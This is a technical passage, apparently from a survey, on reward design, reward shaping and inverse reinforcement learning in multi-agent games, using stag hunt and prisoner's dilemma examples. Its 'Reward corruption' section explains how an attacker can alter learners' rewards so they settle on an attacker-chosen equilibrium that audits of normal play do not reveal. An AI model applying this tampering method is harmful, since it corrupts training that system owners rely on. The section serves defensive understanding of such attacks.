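None of these methods determines which outcome is good. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, two agents choose between a fast and a slow service. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same service, each gets half that payoff. An outsider promises 10 to the first agent if both choose fast, and 10 to the second if both choose slow. The first agent then chooses fast, the second chooses slow, and the outsider pays nothing. If the outsider swapped the promises, the second agent would get the 6 instead, and the outsider would still pay nothing.

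The total payoff doesn't settle such questions either. Willis and colleagues' 2023 paper describes a version of the dilemma in which one agent's payoffs are three times as large. One arrangement that makes cooperation dominant gives both agents equal rewards, and the first agent could fairly object that it produced most of the total. The paper also points out that cooperation can harm outsiders, as when firms collude. A designer can include some of these concerns in the optimisation, for example by maximising the worst-off agent's return, but someone still has to choose the objective and decide whose returns count.

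The agents need to accept the change only if the designer doesn't own them. A company that trains its own robots can train them on the new reward. Separately owned agents have no reason to refuse a promise of extra payments, but reward sharing needs a binding agreement and a currency that everyone values equally. In the prisoner's dilemma, signing is easy to justify because the alternative is mutual defection. In Chicken, an agent does best by defecting against a cooperator but prefers to cooperate with a defector. An agent that expects the other to give way would therefore earn 4 without the agreement and 3 with it. Willis and colleagues concede that in such games no agreement is rational under every belief about what the other agents will do.

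The calculations also need a model of the game. McMahan and colleagues assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities, and Ma, Wu and Zhu assume that it knows the original payoffs. If the designer believes that an agent gains 2 by defecting and offers a reward of 2.1 for cooperating, but the true gain is 2.5, the agents will still defect. A safety margin helps guard against such errors. If every payoff estimate is off by at most e, the difference between two payoffs is off by at most 2e, so a margin above 2e keeps the target stable in a one-shot game. The margin adds little to the rewards the designer gives out when it applies to outcomes that don't occur, but much more when it applies to the target itself. In a Markov game, errors in the transition probabilities add to the uncertainty.

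### Reward corruption

An attacker who can alter learners' rewards faces the same optimisation problem as a designer, but chooses a target that serves their own interests. Wu and colleagues; Ma, Wu and Zhu; and Han and colleagues all say their methods can be used for either purpose.

In the stag hunt, suppose an attacker wants both hunters to hunt hare. Raising the payoff for hunting hare while the other hunts stag from 3 to 4.1 makes hare dominant. Once both hunters have learned to hunt hare, they almost never reach the altered outcome, so nearly all the rewards they receive are genuine. A defender who audits only the rewards from normal play would see hunters who appear to have settled on the safer equilibrium by themselves. To catch the change, the defender has to test the rewards for joint actions that the trained agents avoid.

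Han and colleagues suggest that careful checking deters attackers by raising the cost of even small changes until leaving the rewards alone is the best option. Restricting rewards to a short list makes crude tampering visible, since an odd value stands out, but their feasibility results imply that an attacker on a general-sum game can still install any joint action using two ordinary values. A two-player zero-sum game that records only wins and losses is better protected, because those two values cannot produce a strict equilibrium without randomising.

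## What does an equivalent game hide about the original?

Reward changes that preserve a game's equilibria can't be detected from how agents play at equilibrium. This helps a designer who wants to shape rewards safely, but it also means an observer can't tell which of many games the agents are playing. For example, two agents that always defect in the prisoner's dilemma look just like two that always hunt hare in the stag hunt. Only the defectors need different payoffs to make cooperation an equilibrium, so an observer who infers the wrong game may choose the wrong remedy.

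### What each kind of data leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour. For a single agent, Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward changes an observer can't detect, even with unlimited data.

| What the observer sees | Reward changes it can't detect |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
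| A policy with logit noise of known strength | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing its average |
| The total reward of each complete episode | Shaping with a potential of zero at the start |
| Noisy comparisons between complete episodes | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete episodes | The same shaping, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
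| Noisy comparisons between parts of episodes | None |

(None of these sources constrains the rewards for transitions that can never happen.)

An observer can learn more from a judge who sometimes makes mistakes. If the judge always picks the better of two episodes, the observer learns only their order. If the judge makes logit errors with λ = 1, it picks the better episode 73% of the time when the returns differ by 1 and 88% of the time when they differ by 2, so the observer can infer the size of the difference from the error rate.

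Ambiguity about the reward is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer. All the sources in the table are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the same environment, but may not be for predicting what the agent would do in a different one.

### Rewards that fit observed play

With several agents, the ambiguity also covers which other equilibria the game has. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) studies the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed joint policy is an equilibrium. If two hunters always hunt stag, stag must pay each of them at least as much as hare when the partner hunts stag, but the payoffs when the partner hunts hare can be anything. Stag could be strictly dominant. It could also be that two stag hunters get 2 each, a lone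 hare hunter gets 2, a lone stag hunter gets −1 and two hare hunters get −10 each. In that game, hunting different animals is also an equilibrium.

The feasible set also always contains the game in which every payoff is 0, as Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*. New agents trained on that game could settle on any outcome, including one hunter chasing the stag alone. *From Behavior to Sparse Graphical Games* (2016) therefore aims only to recover some game with the same pure equilibria as the true one.

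Randomised play reveals only a little more. If both hunters choose stag 2/3 of the time, an observer can infer that stag's advantage over hare when the partner hunts stag and its advantage when the partner hunts hare are in the ratio 1 to −2, but not which of the two is positive. A hunter that lost 1 by choosing stag over hare beside a stag hunter and gained 2 by doing so beside a hare hunter would also be indifferent, although it would want to do the opposite of its partner.

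The feasible set is also hard to estimate from samples. Suppose one hunter always hunts stag and the other has done so in every round observed so far. If the second hunter never takes the hare, its reward for stag must be at least its reward for hare. If it takes the hare once in a thousand rounds and is still exactly at equilibrium, the two rewards must be equal. An observer needs about 3,000 rounds for a 95% chance of seeing this happen, and that number grows without limit as the action gets rarer. Barbara and colleagues prove that no fixed number of samples is enough for exact equilibria. The problem becomes learnable if every action in use has some minimum probability, or if the players may be slightly off equilibrium. In the second case, halving the allowed gap doubles the number needed.

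### Counting equations

Logit noise gives the observer one equation per player for each action beyond the first. With λ = 1, the log-odds of choosing one action over another equal its average payoff advantage. At this noise level, the hunters in the original stag hunt choose stag about 20% of the time, so stag's average advantage over hare is −1.41. A game in which hare is better by 1.41 whatever the partner does would produce the same play. The observer can't distinguish the two games from play alone, because there is only one equation per hunter for two unknown advantages, one for each action the partner might take.

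Freihaut and Ramponi get a second equation by assuming that both hunters have the same payoffs but different noise levels. One then hunts stag 78% of the time and the other 89%. These frequencies are enough to work out that stag's advantage over hare is about 3 when the other hunter hunts stag and about −1 when the other hunts hare, but not to recover the payoffs themselves.

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, give a general condition for identifying the payoffs of a two-player zero-sum game from observed play. They assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, so an observer has to find d weights. If the players have m and n actions, their play provides m + n − 2 linear equations. The weights are unique exactly when d of these equations are independent.

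In the game of Top and Left, where the nonzero payments are 2 and 1, players with λ = 1 choose Top 52% of the time and Left 36% of the time. These two frequencies give an observer two equations for the payments. If the observer knows which two payments are 0, the only solution is 2 and 1. If the observer knows only that the game is zero-sum, many other games also fit. In one of them, Top is always better by 0.09 for the row player and Right is always better by 0.57 for the column player. Players with λ = 1 behave the same way in both games, but their behavior differs once they become more careful. As the noise disappears, play in the original game approaches the mixture with 1/3 on Top and 1/3 on Left, while play in the other game approaches Top and Right every time.

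Having enough equations doesn't guarantee that they are independent. If the two nonzero payments were equal, both players would choose each action half the time whatever the stakes, and the two equations would be the same.

Liao and colleagues tested both situations with 1,000 to a million observations, repeating each experiment 100 times. With two weights and a unique solution, the payoff errors shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. With six weights and no unique solution, the payoffs didn't converge to the true ones, but the equilibrium computed from them converged to the true equilibrium. Matching the equilibrium is a weak test of the payoffs, because the method selects payoffs that reproduce the observed play.

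In a Markov game, the reward at one step is unique only if the rank condition holds at that step and all later ones, because finding it requires subtracting the value of later states. In Liao and colleagues' Markov game, ten times as much data cut the error in the equilibrium by about 66% but the error in the rewards by only 42%.

The condition also assumes that the observer knows λ. Otherwise, the observer can recover only the product of λ and the payoffs from play. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) recovers λ and the payoffs separately, but only by assuming that the overall size of the reward weights is known.

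Freihaut and Ramponi say that noise makes the equilibrium unique. This is true in zero-sum games but not in general, since the stag hunt has three logit equilibria at λ = 10. An observer can still use the equations in the stag hunt, but the recovered payoffs will predict three possible outcomes.

### New transition rules

Suppose a hunter can either hunt hares for a reward of 2 or drive a stag towards a trap. Driving works 80% of the time, and when it does, it pays 4 on the next step. Rewards are not discounted. Here are three rewards that give driving the same value, and what happens when the terrain changes and driving works only 30% of the time.

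| Reward | Value of driving at 80% | Value of driving at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 4 on the step after the stag is trapped | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Potential-based: 4 when the stag is trapped, then 4 − 4 = 0 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Averaged: 3.2 for driving, nothing later | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Under the new rules, the hunter should switch to hares. With the averaged reward, the hunter keeps driving, because that reward was calculated with the old 80%. Potential-based shaping gives the right answer because its terms cancel along every sequence of states, however likely each sequence is. The new rules may create new equilibria, but the shaped and unshaped games will have the same equilibria as each other, as long as the discount factor in the shaping formula matches the agents'.

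Rewards averaged over next states are easy to produce by accident. Freihaut and Ramponi's formula for the feasible rewards contains such an average because their rewards depend on the state and actions but not on the next state. Ablin and Cohen's rewriting of symmetric zero-sum games also uses these averages, so it would have to be recalculated if the transition rules changed. A Markov game can lose its game potential when the agents' actions begin to affect the next state.

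Skalse and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result for rewards that depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability and gives a reward of 1 either way. An observer who knows only the action's average reward can't rule out a reward of 101 for A and −99 for B. If the chance of reaching A falls to 49%, the average under that reward falls from 1 to −1. In general, wherever the transition probabilities change, some reward that fits the old data can give any average under the new rules. When the probabilities change only slightly, a large shift in the average requires very large rewards, so an observer who can bound the rewards can also bound the shift.

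Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to separate shaping from the reward underneath. For each agent they train a classifier to distinguish expert play from the play of learning agents. Its score has the form

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is meant to recover the reward and h acts as a shaping potential that absorbs the ambiguity. The learners are trained to fool the classifier. In a game where one agent tries to reach a target and an adversary tries to stop it, the correlation between learned and true returns averaged 0.69, compared with 0.45 for an earlier imitation method. The earlier method wasn't designed to recover rewards, so this comparison doesn't show how much h contributed. The formula also doesn't force the intended split. Since g sees the action, it could learn the averaged reward of 3.2 for driving and leave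 h at zero.

### A replaced or added agent

For one hunter, the partner's behavior is part of the transition rules. If drives succeed 80% of the time because the partner usually closes the trap, replacing the partner with a less reliable one has the same effect as changing the terrain. After the replacement, the original and potential-based rewards still agree, but the averaged reward no longer agrees with them.

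Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this to identify rewards. They assume that each agent adds a fixed multiple of the others' average reward to its own, and call that multiple its altruism. If altruism is known, the logit play of one group determines the agents' own rewards only up to averaged shaping, where the averages depend on how the partners play. A second group changes those averages, so it rules out candidate rewards that fitted the first group by coincidence. The true hunter gives up on driving when paired with the unreliable partner, but a hunter with the averaged reward doesn't. If every agent appears in two groups that differ enough, its own rewards are determined up to a constant. One extra agent and three observed groups can be enough.

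Separating an agent's own reward from its altruism matters when a designer wants to reuse the estimated reward. An agent may help a partner because it values the partner's reward or because the task itself rewards it. Villin and Dimitrakakis found that new agents trained to be altruistic could be adversarial when the training used estimates that mixed up the two.

In one-shot games, a positive affine transformation of rewards is safe no matter which policy replaces a player, because it preserves every best response. Preserving the equilibria isn't enough. For example, lowering the column player's reward for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2 keeps the prisoner's dilemma's only equilibrium. But if a program that always cooperates replaces the row player, the column player's best response is to defect in the original game and to cooperate in the altered one.

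Games that differ only in reward scale can lead to different choices about adding an agent. Two teammates who each receive the team's total reward have the same incentives as two who each receive half. Suppose the pair's total reward is 8 and they can admit a third member who would raise it to 9. Teammates who each receive the total would admit the third member, but teammates who split it equally would refuse because their shares would fall from 4 to 3.

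### Agents who commit or bargain

An opponent-dependent offset can change what a leader commits to and can also remove the reason for a contract. In the original prisoner's dilemma, both agents would sign a binding agreement to cooperate because it gives them 3 each instead of 1. In the version that subtracts from each agent's payoff what defecting would have earned, mutual cooperation gives −2 each and mutual defection gives 0, so neither would sign.

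Rescaling matters once the agents can pay each other. Multiplying the row player's payoffs in the original dilemma by 10 makes the total payoff highest when only the row player defects, instead of when both players cooperate. The pair then does best if the row player defects and compensates the column player for cooperating.

Potential-based shaping leaves such deals unchanged, because it shifts an agent's return equally under every joint plan, including the one followed if there is no deal. But it can distort a choice between playing the game and taking an option outside it. In the delayed stag hunt, mutual stag is worth 3.6 to each hunter at the start, but shaping reduces this to 1.6 if the starting state has a potential of 2. A hunter offered 2.5 to stay at home should refuse, but one that compares the offer with its shaped return would accept. Setting the starting state's potential to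 zero avoids this.

One-shot play cannot reveal an opponent-dependent offset, whatever the noise level or partner, but asking agents to choose between outcomes can. A hunter asked to choose between mutual stag and mutual hare would pick stag in the original game and hare in the offset version. By the reasoning behind Skalse and colleagues' result on lotteries, enough such questions determine an agent's payoffs up to a constant and a positive factor. Because that factor is unknown, payoffs still cannot be compared between agents. Asking how much each agent would pay for an outcome puts their payoffs on a common scale only if a unit of money is worth the same to both.
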